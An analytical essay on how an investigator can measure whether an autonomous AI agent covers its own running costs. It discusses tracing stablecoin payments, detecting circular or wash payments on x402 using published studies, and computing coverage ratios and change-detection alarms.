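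*Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) notes that investigators can, in principle, trace bitcoin back to the transaction that created the coins. Tracing USDC back that far would be pointless, because Circle issued all of it. Well before reaching that point, a trace would start to connect unrelated people. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) reports that when researchers used the poison and haircut rules to follow the coins from a couple of major thefts in 2014, the trail reached more than 90% of active bitcoin wallets by 2017. An investigator who went back far enough might trace payments from many of an agent's real customers to its creator.

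The trace should therefore stop at the first person or company that received the money as its own and was free to spend it on something else. Suppose the creator pays a designer $500 in January, and the designer hires the agent for $20 in June. The $20 counts as the designer's money, unless the creator arranged the purchase. The law has a similar stopping point, since a person who accepts stolen money in good faith in exchange for something of value can generally keep it.

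A time limit can also help. Möser and colleagues suggested one for blacklists because a very old theft could otherwise come to light and affect a huge number of later transactions. For an agent, a transfer from the creator to the payer deserves attention if it happened the day before a purchase, but usually not if it happened three years earlier.

### Where the trail ends

Sometimes the investigator has to stop before identifying anyone, probably most often because the money has entered a custodial service. These companies, which include most large exchanges, hold customers' money in shared wallets and record each customer's balance in their own databases. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Blockchain Analysis Mistakes that Impede Crypto Investigations* reports the tracing firm Chainalysis as saying that the blockchain alone can't show where money goes after it reaches a customer's deposit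 address at such a service.

If a creator deposits $100 at an exchange and withdraws $100 to the agent, the agent's money comes from the exchange's wallet. FIFO would trace it to whoever had the oldest unspent deposit there, who is almost certainly a stranger, so the investigator would mistake the creator's top-up for a stranger's payment. Some customers' money may not correspond to any coins. *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) found that many exchanges no longer gave their customers actual bitcoin.

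Payment companies, marketplaces and wallet apps that pay many users from one address cause the same problem. A hundred customers of such a platform can look like one large client, and a creator who uses it can look like a business. A system like the Agent Commerce Protocol is an exception because its escrow contract records a client's address for each job.

The investigator can often trace an unusual amount, such as $83.17, across a bridge by matching the deposit to the withdrawal. But if ten people each send $100 within a few minutes, and the bridge's records don't link deposits to withdrawals, the trace ends at the bridge.

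A mixer is a service designed to hide where money came from. In Tornado Cash, for example, many people deposit equal amounts of ether and later withdraw them to new addresses. *Tracing Your Account* (2026) says such services make the flow of funds impossible to observe directly, and instead looks for signs that two accounts belong to the same person. An investigator could still apply FIFO to a mixer's deposits and withdrawals, but this wouldn't reveal who paid the agent. Anderson and colleagues like using it on stolen coins, because the risk of being assigned one would discourage honest people from using mixers.

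Other evidence may still suggest who sent the money. If the creator's known address sent $100 to an exchange and the agent received $99.50 from the same exchange ten minutes later, the payment is quite likely a top-up from the creator. The exchange's account records could confirm it. Without evidence like this, the source stays unresolved. Even the use of a mixer isn't evidence that the creator sent the money, because a customer might use one for privacy.

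### Reporting unresolved money

The investigator should record money they can't trace to a payer on the unresolved line of the ledger and report the result as a range. The low end includes none of this money as outside income, and the high end includes all of it.

Suppose an agent costs $300 to run for a month. It receives $200 from identified customers, $100 from its creator and $150 from an unidentified sender through an exchange. Its outside income is between $200 and $350, which is anywhere from $100 below its costs to $50 above them, so the investigator can't say whether it covered them. If it had cost $400 to run, its outside income would have fallen short even if the whole $150 had come from outsiders.

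Dividing the $150 in the same proportions as the identified money would be a mistake, because there is no reason to think that people who pay through an exchange resemble the identified payers. A creator who wanted to hide top-ups would be especially likely to send them through an exchange. Two-thirds of the identified money came from customers, so dividing the $150 this way would add $100 to outside income and make the agent appear to break even exactly.

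Better records can narrow the range. If the creator's exchange statement shows that $90 of the $150 was the creator's own withdrawal, the agent's outside income was at most $260. The investigator could then report that outside income didn't cover the agent's $300 of costs, even without knowing who sent the other $60.

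## Testing whether paying customers are independent of the creator

An agent's creator may control the wallets that buy its work, so an investigator can overstate the agent's outside income even after tracing every payment in its ledger to a wallet and matching each one to a finished job.

Suppose an agent sells web searches for ten cents each, and its creator pays the agent's $300 monthly bill by card. Once a week, the creator also does the following:

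1. Send $10 to each of ten wallets.
2. Have each wallet buy 100 searches from the agent.
3. Withdraw $98 of the $100 that the agent received.

After four weeks, the creator has bought everything the agent sold, which the blockchain shows as 4,000 sales worth $400. The creator has also paid $300 in bills and withdrawn $392. An investigator who accepts the sales as earned income will report that the agent earned a third more than it cost to run, and the agent will seem to support its creator. The $400 should be counted with the creator's top-ups. The creator's net contribution is then $308, which is the $300 in bills plus the $8 still in the agent's wallet.

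Payments like these are circular, because the creator's money comes back to the creator. The equivalent on an exchange is wash trading. With x402, they cost the creator very little, because the money returns and the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that facilitators paid about $355,583 in fees for all 136.7 million payments in their study, or about a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996.

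Some creators have a reason to make circular payments. Public websites rank x402 services by number of completed payments, and some token promoters cite payment counts as a sign of demand. Circular payments can also be innocent, such as when a developer tests a new service or a company moves money between its own accounts. They aren't income in either case, so the investigator doesn't need to prove a motive.

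### Why the usual signs of fake trade are weak here

Researchers have looked for fake trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, in markets for digital collectibles and among people who open many wallets to collect free tokens. Most of the warning signs they use depend on honest customers behaving like people, but on x402 honest customers are often software too.

| Warning sign | Why it looks suspicious | How honest x402 customers can produce it |
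|---|---|---|
| One address funded many of the buyers | One person may own them all | A wallet company fills its customers' wallets from one treasury |
| Identical or round amounts | A script probably chose them | The seller charges a fixed price, such as a tenth of a cent per request |
| Payments at regular intervals, day and night | People sleep | A program checks a price every ten seconds |
| Very high volume | Few people trade that often | An agent may need thousands of answers a day |

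On an exchange, an investigator can look for signs of a sham trade in the bids, offers and price changes. An x402 payment is a plain transfer, so it has none of these.

When several paying wallets share a funder, that funder may not control what they buy. A wallet company, for example, may fund its customers' wallets while each customer decides separately what to buy. A creator can also avoid the pattern by funding each wallet from a different exchange account. A shared funder is still probably the most tempting sign to rely on, because it produces a neat cluster on a chart.

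A case on the Polygon blockchain shows what an investigator can learn from these signs. In *x402 on Polygon*, an article for the research firm Four Pillars, Jun (2026) examined about 2.1 million payments from the second half of January 2026. Thirty new wallets made 91.8% of them. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. The wallets' daily totals were almost identical, and all thirty sharply reduced their payments at the start of February.

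One person or a small group probably ran the thirty wallets. However, the receiving address belonged to AIsa, a platform that charges agents for each piece of data they collect from sites such as X. The wallets could have been agents collecting data on a schedule, or bots that somebody ran to inflate the platform's numbers. Jun concluded that blockchain data alone couldn't show which. In August, Bitquery found another 5.7 million one-cent payments to the same address, totaling $57,115, and described the money as cycling between groups of wallets.

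Automated filters run into the same difficulty. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) describes one from a small analytics project that publishes its rules. It flags a seller as a "wash farm" if the seller had at least ten buyers in 30 days, the buyers made similar numbers of payments, and either of these is true:

- At least 80% of the buyers typically paid the same amount.
- At least 70% of the buyers made their first payment within the same half hour.

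The rule flagged a seller with 60 buyers, of whom 97% typically paid the same amount and 88% started within the same half hour. That looks like one person running a script, but the rule would also flag an agent that sells a five-cent weather report to fifty unrelated subscribers every morning. As of April 2026, x402watch hadn't yet added checks on who funded the buyers or where the seller's money went.

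The timing of payments still provides some evidence. For each payer with at least 50 payments, Ling and colleagues measured how strongly activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where zero means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for customers of services that advertised publicly and had no known operator behind them, and 0.08 for payers in the group the study classed as fictitious. A daily rhythm suggests that people are using the service, but a flat rate is poor evidence that they aren't, since a legitimate agent that monitors prices all night would also score close to zero.

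Some popular signs of fictitious customers are less common among them than among payers overall. One such sign is a wallet that is active for only one day. In the study, this was true of about 2% of the fictitious group, compared with about 73% of all payers. Someone who runs many wallets has good reason to reuse them.

### Following the money out of the group

Ling and colleagues test whether a payment's value reaches anyone outside the group of wallets linked to the payer. They use the term "value closure" for cases where the money stays inside the group.

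Suppose a wallet company puts $10 into each of fifty customers' wallets, and the customers spend $300 in total with an agent that sells weather reports. If the agent spends $200 on servers and keeps $100, the money has left the wallet company. If the agent instead sends $295 to the address that filled the customers' wallets, most of the money is back where it started. Custodial wallets explain why one address funded all the buyers, but not why the seller would send its revenue there. An x402 sale doesn't require that transfer, so somebody chose to add it.

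There could still be a good reason for it. The wallet company might also sell access to AI models, for example, and the $295 might be the agent's bill. The investigator would need an invoice to check.

Money that comes back is therefore strong evidence that the customers aren't independent, but finding no such return is much weaker evidence that they are. A creator can withdraw the agent's receipts through an exchange, which hides the return, or leave them in the agent's wallet. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, usually less than a cent at a time. The receiving address had made only six transfers out. Because so little money had moved on, the test can't distinguish a very busy customer from a creator who hasn't collected yet.

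The money can also end up with a genuine supplier. Suppose a creator funds ten wallets, has them buy from the agent, and lets the agent spend the proceeds on its server. The money leaves the creator's group when the agent pays the hosting company, but the supposed sales were only the creator's own funding passed through the wallets. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent supports itself should therefore also check how much money came into the group from outside.

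### Sorting the payments on Base

Ling and colleagues applied their test to 280 days of payments on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted a USDC transfer as an x402 payment if it had an AuthorizationUsed event and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 payers to 116,781 recipients. Without the facilitator condition, the total would have been $772 million.

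They then grouped wallets into clusters using two rules:

- **Shared funder.** The same address funded the wallets, often with identical amounts. The funder counts only if nearly all the wallets it funds belong to one operator. Exchanges, bridges and other addresses that serve the public can't link wallets.
- **Matching addresses.** The wallets' addresses have an improbable pattern in common, such as the same last few characters. Addresses normally look random, but software can keep generating them until it finds some with a chosen ending.

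The restriction on funders prevents some obvious mistakes. For example, three wallets in the study got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, and the rules didn't link them to those exchanges' other customers.

Each payment then went into one of three classes:

| Class | What qualifies | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the payment is inside a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
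| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from the three wallets that had received money from Binance and Gate. In November 2025 these wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times, then stopped within two seconds of one another. This is the firmest result in the study, because a wallet that pays itself hasn't bought anything.

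The rest of the fictitious class consists of four closed clusters, whose receiving addresses handled $779,489 and sent none of it outside. Ling and colleagues treat the whole class as certainly manufactured. That may be too strong for the closed clusters, because a company could charge its customers by card and use x402 only to count their requests. The customers would then be real, even though the x402 money never left the company. But the closed clusters made only about 1% of all payments, so reclassifying them would change little.

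The internal class depends more on the clustering rules. In one large cluster, which includes the services t54 and lucyos, less than 1% of 29.5 million payments went to anyone outside the cluster, and 70% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. In the ainalyst cluster, four payers made 8.9 million payments inside the cluster and 1,139 outside it.

Because a shared funder doesn't prove common control, Ling and colleagues also recalculated their result without the clusters linked only by a shared funder. Fictitious and internal payments make up 84.98% of the total. If all the internal clusters linked only by a shared funder were actually made up of independent parties, the figure would fall to 72.38%. Removing the largest cluster, lnpay, from the original figure would reduce it to 61.90%. So the conclusion that most payments stayed within linked groups doesn't depend on any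 one cluster.

### The lnpay loop

lnpay's receiving address took in 23% of all the x402 payments in the study. According to Ling and colleagues, the money moved like this:

1. A funding address started with $10,000 and sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets.
2. The wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's receiving address, which averages out at about 1.3 cents each. They made none to an outside seller.
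3. The receiving address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it, or 98.34%, back to the funding address.

The starting $10,000 would have filled at most 250 wallets, and the receipts were more than 41 times that amount, so the same money evidently circulated many times. The wallets also received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from other wallets in the fleet.

These payments count as internal, not fictitious, because the remaining $6,917 of lnpay's receipts went elsewhere. Under this strict distinction, a cluster would have counted as fictitious if it had returned every cent.

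If the receiving address had belonged to an AI agent, an investigator who looked only at its inflows would have recorded $415,765 of outside income, enough to run the agent for more than 47 years at a dollar an hour. Tracing where the money came from would have shown that the fleet received only $314 through x402 from anyone else.

lnpay may still have customers. Its product page is titled "AIsa Payment Gateway", so it appears to belong to the same platform as the receiving address in the Polygon case. Customers might pay the platform by card, while the platform uses the fleet of wallets to track how much data they use. Ling and colleagues make no claim about lnpay's intentions or its business outside the blockchain. But even if every request was genuine, lnpay's income would be what its customers paid by card, which could be much more or much less than $415,765, and only its billing records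 would show the amount.

### How much of the trade could be independent

After removing the fictitious payments, Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade was worth at most $20,258,746. This total includes both the internal and unattributed classes, so it treats lnpay and similar clusters as possibly independent. With the unattributed class alone, the maximum is $12.8 million.

The low estimate is $187,861, the total of unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public x402 catalogue. That is only 1.4% of the about $13.3 million that reached those services. The rest of the unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue. Some of these may belong to private businesses, and others may be ordinary wallets.

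The high end of the range is 108 times the low end. The low end, $187,861, is the amount with the best evidence behind it, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the clustering rules can miss a link between a payer and a seller. If a creator used a separate exchange withdrawal to fund each fake customer, those customers' payments to a catalogue service would count toward that figure.

The catalogue also suggests that most sellers receive little. Its 25,163 listings on Base used only 811 receiving addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment. The median lifetime revenue of those 624 was $3.96, enough to run an agent for just under four hours at a dollar an hour. Only 249 had received at least $10. These amounts include payments from anyone, so some of the money could have come from creators' test purchases.

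Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, found a similar result in a much broader group. Among the 54,383 addresses that received a signed USDC payment on Base in August, the median received $2.50 that month. Fewer than 6% of the addresses that received a payment in July received another in August.

Ling and colleagues also studied the unattributed payers' behaviour. Seven people reviewed summaries of 500 payers' activity and labelled each payer organic, non-organic or ambiguous. Three statistical models were trained on those labels, and their combined votes classed 87.82% of all 457,400 unattributed payers as non-organic. But the people doing the labelling had only the same weak signs to go on, so if they mistook honest agents for fakes, the models would have learned to do so too. Ling and colleagues accept this and leave the result out of their estimates of independent trade.

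The blockchain also doesn't show whether a seller delivered anything. The low estimate uses only one catalogue, so sales by services listed elsewhere could raise it. The study of Solana is rougher but found a similar pattern. One address supplied the first money for 57% of 227,133 payers.

### Other counts and who publishes them

Companies that sell blockchain analysis have made their own estimates. Hodge, writing for TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.62 million.

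Hodge removed about half the money, and so did Ling's team, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The self-payments on Base were worth about $23 million, which could account for most of the $27 million Hodge removed. The two methods could therefore both exclude self-payments but classify nearly all other payments differently.

Hodge's range of 0.6% to 7.5% for the share that came from AI agents is based on two tests. The looser test, which gave about $1.9 million, counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test, which gave about $154,000, also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to be listed in the ERC-8004 registry or to have paid more than one seller. Hodge points out that an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price would look like an ordinary script under these tests.

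Those percentages measure whether the buyer is an AI agent, not whether the buyer is independent of the seller. A creator's AI agent could pass the stricter test while buying from another of the creator's agents, and a human customer using a simple script could fail it even though the payment would be outside income.

Many published figures rely on a filter from the data company Artemis, but the filter's full rules are secret. Levine writes in *The honest number behind AI agent payments* that the filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle money between addresses. For one 30-day period, Levine compares a published figure of $24 million with about $3 million on the blockchain and $1.6 million after filtering. According to Four Pillars, the filter flagged an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90.21% on the worst day.

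Artemis keeps the rules private so that projects can't learn how to avoid them. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy means outsiders can't check whether the filter removes honest agents or misses well-disguised loops.

Visa used the Artemis data in a joint report, which puts x402 payment volume at $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions from May 2025 to 21 April 2026, after removing identified wash trades and tests. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a higher total from a joint analysis by the two companies, and says that about 4,000 wallets did roughly 90% of the spending. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of nearly 14 cents, so it may have meant the median.

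The filter probably keeps tens of millions of payments that Ling and colleagues would exclude because they stayed inside linked clusters. They found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base, and fewer than 50 million x402 payments of any kind on Solana, by late June. Even if all of those were genuine, reaching Visa's total would take nearly 40 million more from other chains and earlier months.

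These firms have a financial interest in how people see agent payments. TRM Labs sells blockchain tracing, and Hodge ends by calling for "agentic compliance". Visa paid for the research with Artemis and is developing payment services for agents. The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) adds that Visa recently helped launch a stablecoin. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would benefit if agent payments grew. His low estimate is a little more convincing because a higher one would have suited his firm better. Ling and colleagues explain their rules in detail, which is the strongest reason to prefer their study, although they had yet to release their data and code.

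The table shows how three of the published rules would treat four invented agents, assuming the investigator can see all the relevant transfers on the blockchain.

| Agent's customers | Hodge's ten-buyer screen | x402watch's wash-farm rule | Ling and colleagues' class | Are the customers independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated companies that buy every day | Removed | Not flagged | Unattributed | Yes |
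| Fifty users of a large wallet company, who each buy the same five-cent report once a day | Kept | Flagged | Unattributed | Yes |
| Twenty wallets that the creator filled from one address, with varied payments and start dates, and receipts that mostly return to that address | Kept | Not flagged | Internal | No |
| Twenty similar wallets that the creator filled through several exchanges, with receipts that stay in the agent's wallet | Kept | Not flagged | Unattributed | No |

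In the third row, only the test of where the money goes detects the creator's twenty wallets, and in the fourth row that test misses them. The unattributed class includes both honest agents and one whose customers are all fake, so an investigator can't take "unattributed" to mean "independent". The result in the second row also depends on the wallet company being large. If it served only those fifty people, the shared-funder rule could put them in a cluster with the agent, and their payments would count as internal.

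### From payments to one agent's accounts

All these studies classify payments or the wallets that made them. None covers an individual agent's full accounts, which would also include its model bills, card income and free computing. Many x402 sellers are ordinary companies that sell data or software, not AI agents, so the median of $3.96 isn't an estimate of what an agent earns.

The shares also describe payments, not agents. If 85% of payments were fictitious or internal, it doesn't follow that 85% of agents have fake customers. Together, lnpay, t54 and the three wallets that paid themselves account for about 65% of the payments on Base, so thousands of small sellers could have genuine customers without much affecting the total.

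An investigator can still use the same methods on one agent. The first step is to set aside payments from the creator's wallets, copies of the agent and any other wallets the creator appears to control. The next is to look for evidence that the remaining customers are real, such as an invoice to a registered company or a customer who confirms the order and can show the finished work.

Suppose an agent costs $400 a month to run and receives $600:

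| Payers | Amount | Evidence | Provisional source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty wallets with the same funder | $420 | The agent sent $390 to the funder, for no known reason | Creator support |
| Four companies | $90 | Each company confirmed its orders | Outside income |
| Six wallets with money from a large exchange | $90 | The agent delivered the work, but nobody has identified the buyers | Unresolved |

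The agent's wallet received $600, but only $90 to $180 of that was outside income, well below the agent's $400 cost. The largest entry, $420, is excluded because the creator appears to control the shared funder, but nobody has proved this. If the funder turned out to be a wallet company with twenty genuine customers, and an invoice showed that the agent had paid it $390 for model access, the $420 would count as outside income. Outside income would then be $510 to $600, enough to cover the agent's costs for the month.

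## Measuring cost coverage and dating a shift to self-support

After sorting an agent's income and costs, an investigator can divide its earned income by its costs to find the share of costs it covers. It is harder to decide how many months to include, and how many months the agent must cover its costs before anyone can say it has started to support itself.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

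> E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

| Term | What it covers | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| E[R] | Expected total revenue | Past income, as an estimate |
| C_inf | Model calls, or rented chips to run a model | Model invoice and usage log |
| C_tool | Outside tools and paid access to language models | Tool invoices and x402 payments |
| C_cloud | Server rental and storage | Hosting invoice |
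| C_tx | Blockchain fees | The ledger |
| C_retry | Calls wasted on failures and retries | Usually the same invoices as the first two costs |

The cost terms overlap. Paid access to a language model fits under both C_inf and C_tool, and a model invoice normally includes failed calls. If $15 of an agent's $80 model invoice went on retries, its total model cost is $80, not $95.

The revenue term is harder to measure because it is an average over possible outcomes, and the ledger records only the outcome that occurred. To last, an agent needs both a reserve and an average surplus. If its income only equals its cost on average and varies at random from month to month, a run of bad months will eventually use up any initial reserve.

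Qu and colleagues count both paid work and trading as revenue, so their condition is closer to sponsor-free coverage than to earned coverage. They also write that the field lacks good benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and operating cost together. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated business test, comes close. In one set of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 managed a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days. It made an average net income of $5,577, and its model calls cost $155.90. But the net-income formula leaves out the cost of model calls, which is listed in a separate column. Subtracting that real cost from the simulated income wouldn't help much either.

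### Calculating the two ratios

The two coverage ratios have the same denominator:

> earned coverage = outside income ÷ full operating cost
>
> sponsor-free coverage = (outside income + trading gains + stolen funds) ÷ full operating cost

Full operating cost includes any bills the creator pays, and trading losses reduce sponsor-free coverage.

Unresolved money gives each ratio a low and a high value, just as it does for outside income. If costs are also uncertain, the low value uses the highest plausible cost and the high value uses the lowest. For example, an agent with $240 of outside income, $90 of unresolved money and costs between $300 and $360 has earned coverage between 0.67 (240 ÷ 360) and 1.10 (330 ÷ 300). The investigator can say that an agent covered its costs only if the low value is at least 1, and that it didn't only if the high value is below 1. Neither is true in this example,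 so the investigator can't tell whether the agent covered its costs.

Income belongs in the month the agent did the work, just as costs belong in the month it used the service. *CoffeeBench* also records revenue on delivery. If a customer pays $600 in January for a year of weekly reports, the agent earns about $50 a month. Counting all $600 in January would overstate its profit that month and understate it for the next eleven.

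To measure coverage over several months, the investigator should divide total income by total cost. Averaging the monthly ratios can give a badly wrong answer when costs vary. An agent that earns $30 against costs of $10 one month, and $10 against costs of $100 the next, has monthly ratios of 3.0 and 0.1, which average 1.55. But its total income is $40 and its total cost is $110, so its coverage is only 0.36.

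### One agent's first year

A hypothetical agent costs $100 a month to run in its first year. Of that, $60 comes from its wallet and $40 from the creator's card. The agent has no trading gains or stolen funds, so its two coverage ratios are equal.

| Month | Outside income | Income ÷ wallet costs ($60) | Income ÷ full cost ($100) | Full-cost coverage, latest three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | – |
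| 2 | $10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | – |
| 3 | $15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | $70 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 5 | $20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 6 | $30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 7 | $60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 8 | $80 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 9 | $105 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 10 | $115 | 1.92 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 11 | $110 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12 | $120 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

In month 4 the agent earned $70 and its wallet spent $60, so an investigator who knew only about the wallet's spending would conclude that the agent was covering its costs. Its total costs were $100, so it covered 70% of them, and the next month its income fell to $20.

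A three-month period removes the false signal in month 4 even if the investigator doesn't know about the card. From month 2 to month 4, the agent earned $95 and its wallet spent $180. But a longer period can't make up for a missing bill, and on wallet costs alone, three-month coverage passes 1 in month 9, a month before it reaches 1.00 on full costs.

Top-ups are also a poor guide to the date. If the creator adds only enough to keep the wallet from running out, the last top-up comes in month 6. Someone who looked only at top-ups would conclude that the agent had supported itself since month 7, even though customers paid only 60% of its costs that month.

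The length of the period also affects the answer. Measured by single months, the agent first covers its full cost in month 9. Measured over three months, it does so in month 10. Measured over six months, it still falls short at the end of the year, with coverage of 0.98. Over the whole year, it earns $740 against costs of $1,200, for coverage of 0.62.

The agent's income exceeded its full cost in every month from month 9, so month 9 is the best estimate of when the shift began. A three-month test first confirmed the shift in month 10. I would not pick either as the true date, but a report that gives only one should make clear which one it is.

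Unresolved money can make the date uncertain. If nobody could identify who paid $30 of the income in month 10, coverage for the three months to month 10 would be between 0.90 and 1.00. The low value would reach 1.00 in month 11, so the investigator would report that the agent met the three-month test in month 10 or 11.

How the creator's $40 is valued matters more. Suppose it buys a flat-rate subscription, and the same model calls would cost $70 at normal prices. Without the subscription, the agent would need $130 a month to run. Its best three months brought in $345, only 88% of the $390 it would need for that period.

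### When one client pays most of the bills

From month 9 to month 12 the agent earned $450 and cost $400, so it covered 113% of its costs. If one client paid $60 a month, the other customers paid $210 in total. Without that client, coverage would fall to 53%.

This calculation is a little harsh because it assumes that the agent's costs stay the same, and an agent with less work would probably make fewer model calls. If serving the client accounted for $40 of the monthly cost, the agent would cost $240 to run over the four months without that client. The remaining customers would cover 88% of that, leaving a much smaller shortfall.

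An agent with one big client is still earning its money, just as a freelancer who works mostly for one company is. If the client is independent of the creator, its payments are outside income, and the creator can't stop them. But the client can stop paying, and others can persuade it to, which makes the agent easier to shut down than one with a hundred small customers.

I think the investigator should therefore report coverage with and without the largest payer, and use the figure that includes that payer as the main one. Wallets that belong to the same client should count as one payer. Otherwise, a client that paid from six wallets would look like six customers, and excluding the largest would remove only part of that client's money.

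### Taking the creator's money out

Coverage compares totals, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have run out of money partway through the period. To check this, the investigator can recalculate the agent's balance as if the creator had stopped paying on a certain date.

*ClawCoin* (2026), a design for a cryptocurrency for agents, describes an agent's balance with a simple equation:

> next balance = balance + revenue − operating cost

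If an agent has a sponsor, the creator's support also goes on the right-hand side. The no-support test removes that support from the chosen date onward, charges the agent for the bills the creator used to pay, and checks whether the balance ever falls below zero.

In the example, suppose the creator leaves at the start of month 9 and the agent has no savings. Its balance would be $5 at the end of that month, then $20, $30 and $50, so it passes. If the creator leaves at the start of month 8, the agent earns $80 and owes $100 that month, so it fails before the profits that begin in month 9.

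An agent with savings could have lost its creator earlier. The table shows the smallest opening balance that would have carried it through to the end of the year:

| Creator's support stops at the start of | Savings needed |
|---|---|
| Month 1 | $510 |
| Month 4 | $240 |
| Month 5 | $210 |
| Month 6 | $130 |
| Month 7 | $60 |
| Month 8 | $20 |
| Month 9 | $0 |

Savings make the test easier to pass, but they may have come from the creator. A creator who gave the agent $510 on the first day and then left could truthfully say that it survived the year without further support, even though the agent covered only 62% of its costs. The investigator should therefore run the test once with the agent's actual savings, to see whether it could have kept going, and once with none, to see whether its income alone was enough. To test for self-funding, the investigator also has to delete any money from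 investors and donors.

Monthly figures can hide a shortage within a month. The agent passes the test from month 9 only if its customers pay before its bills fall due. If the server bill is due on the first of the month and customers pay on the twentieth, an agent without savings fails on the first. This test therefore has to count income when the cash arrived, even though the coverage ratios count it when the agent did the work. The investigator should use actual payment dates where possible.

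The test also assumes that nothing else would have changed. A real agent that lost its creator might switch to a cheaper model, which could save it or drive its customers away. It might also have no way to pay a bill that had been charged to the creator's card. *ClawCoin* points out that the same dollar balance buys different amounts of computing as prices move, so a price cut could help an agent pass even if it gained no customers.

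A creator who wants better evidence could stop paying for three months and let the agent manage on its own. That would test the agent's access to its accounts as well as its income, but only if nobody else took the creator's place.

An agent's real balance doesn't by itself show whether the agent is self-supporting. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a design in which a blockchain program charges an agent a fee in every cycle of its operation and rejects the cycle if the agent's account falls below a survival floor. The design is useful because it makes the agent's running costs hard to avoid, but a creator's top-up would keep the account above the floor just as well as a customer's payment.

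### An alarm that adds up small surpluses

An investigator who follows an agent month by month needs a rule for when to announce a change. A single good month is too little, and waiting a whole year could be too slow. One option is a cumulative-sum alarm, which keeps a running total of the agent's monthly surpluses but never lets the total go below zero:

> new total = old total + outside income − full cost, or zero if that is negative

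The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit the investigator set in advance. The reset to zero matters because the agent in the example lost $510 in its first eight months. Without the reset, the total would take years of small profits to get back above zero, and the alarm would not go off until long after the agent's finances had changed.

With a limit of $25, the alarm in the example works like this:

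| Month | Surplus | Running total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Negative every month | $0 | No |
| 9 | $5 | $5 | No |
| 10 | $15 | $20 | No |
| 11 | $10 | $30 | Yes |
| 12 | $20 | $50 | Yes |

The alarm goes off in month 11, but the total was last at zero at the end of month 8, so the estimated start of the change is month 9. These running totals match the balances in the no-support test from month 9, because both start at zero and include the same surpluses.

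A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The alarm would go off in month 10 with a limit of $10, and in month 12 with a limit of $40. The right limit depends on how much the agent's income normally varies. An agent that can make $200 one month and $20 the next needs a higher limit than one with steady subscribers.

One very large job could still trigger the alarm by itself, so the investigator can cap how much any month adds to the total. With a cap of $20 and a limit of $25, the agent would need at least two profitable months to trigger it. The cap wouldn't affect the example, where no month's surplus is above $20.

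The alarm is only as reliable as the cost figures, though. If the investigator left out the costs charged to the creator's card, month 4 would show a surplus of $10. The loss in month 5 would bring the total back to zero, so this false signal would do no harm. But the total would then reach $20 in month 8 and $65 in month 9, and the alarm would go off two months early.

A second alarm can detect the opposite change by adding up losses. If the big client left after month 12 and income fell to $60, the agent would lose $40 in the first month, enough to trigger an alarm set at $25. If the agent had saved $50 since losing its creator, those savings would cover losses at that rate for little more than a month.

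### Why most positive findings could be wrong

A test that works well on one agent can give misleading results across a large group if self-funding agents are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents fund themselves, and the test catches 80% of those but wrongly passes 5% of the others. It would then pass 8 self-funding agents and about 50 that don't fund themselves.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
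|---|---|---|
| 10 self-funding agents | 8 | 2 |
| 990 other agents | About 50 | About 940 |

About 58 agents pass the test, but only 8 of them (14%) fund themselves. The test gives the wrong answer for only about 5% of agents, but agents that don't fund themselves outnumber those that do by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

If 100 of the 1,000 agents were self-funding, the same test would correctly pass 80 of them and wrongly pass 45 of the other 900, so nearly two-thirds of its passes would be right. An investigator therefore needs a rough idea of how common self-funding is before deciding how far to trust a pass.

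Anyone who checks an agent every month and announces the first pass will make more mistakes than a 5% error rate suggests. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each month, it would have a 46% chance of wrongly passing at least once in a year. The true figure would probably be lower because monthly results aren't fully independent, especially when the three-month periods overlap.

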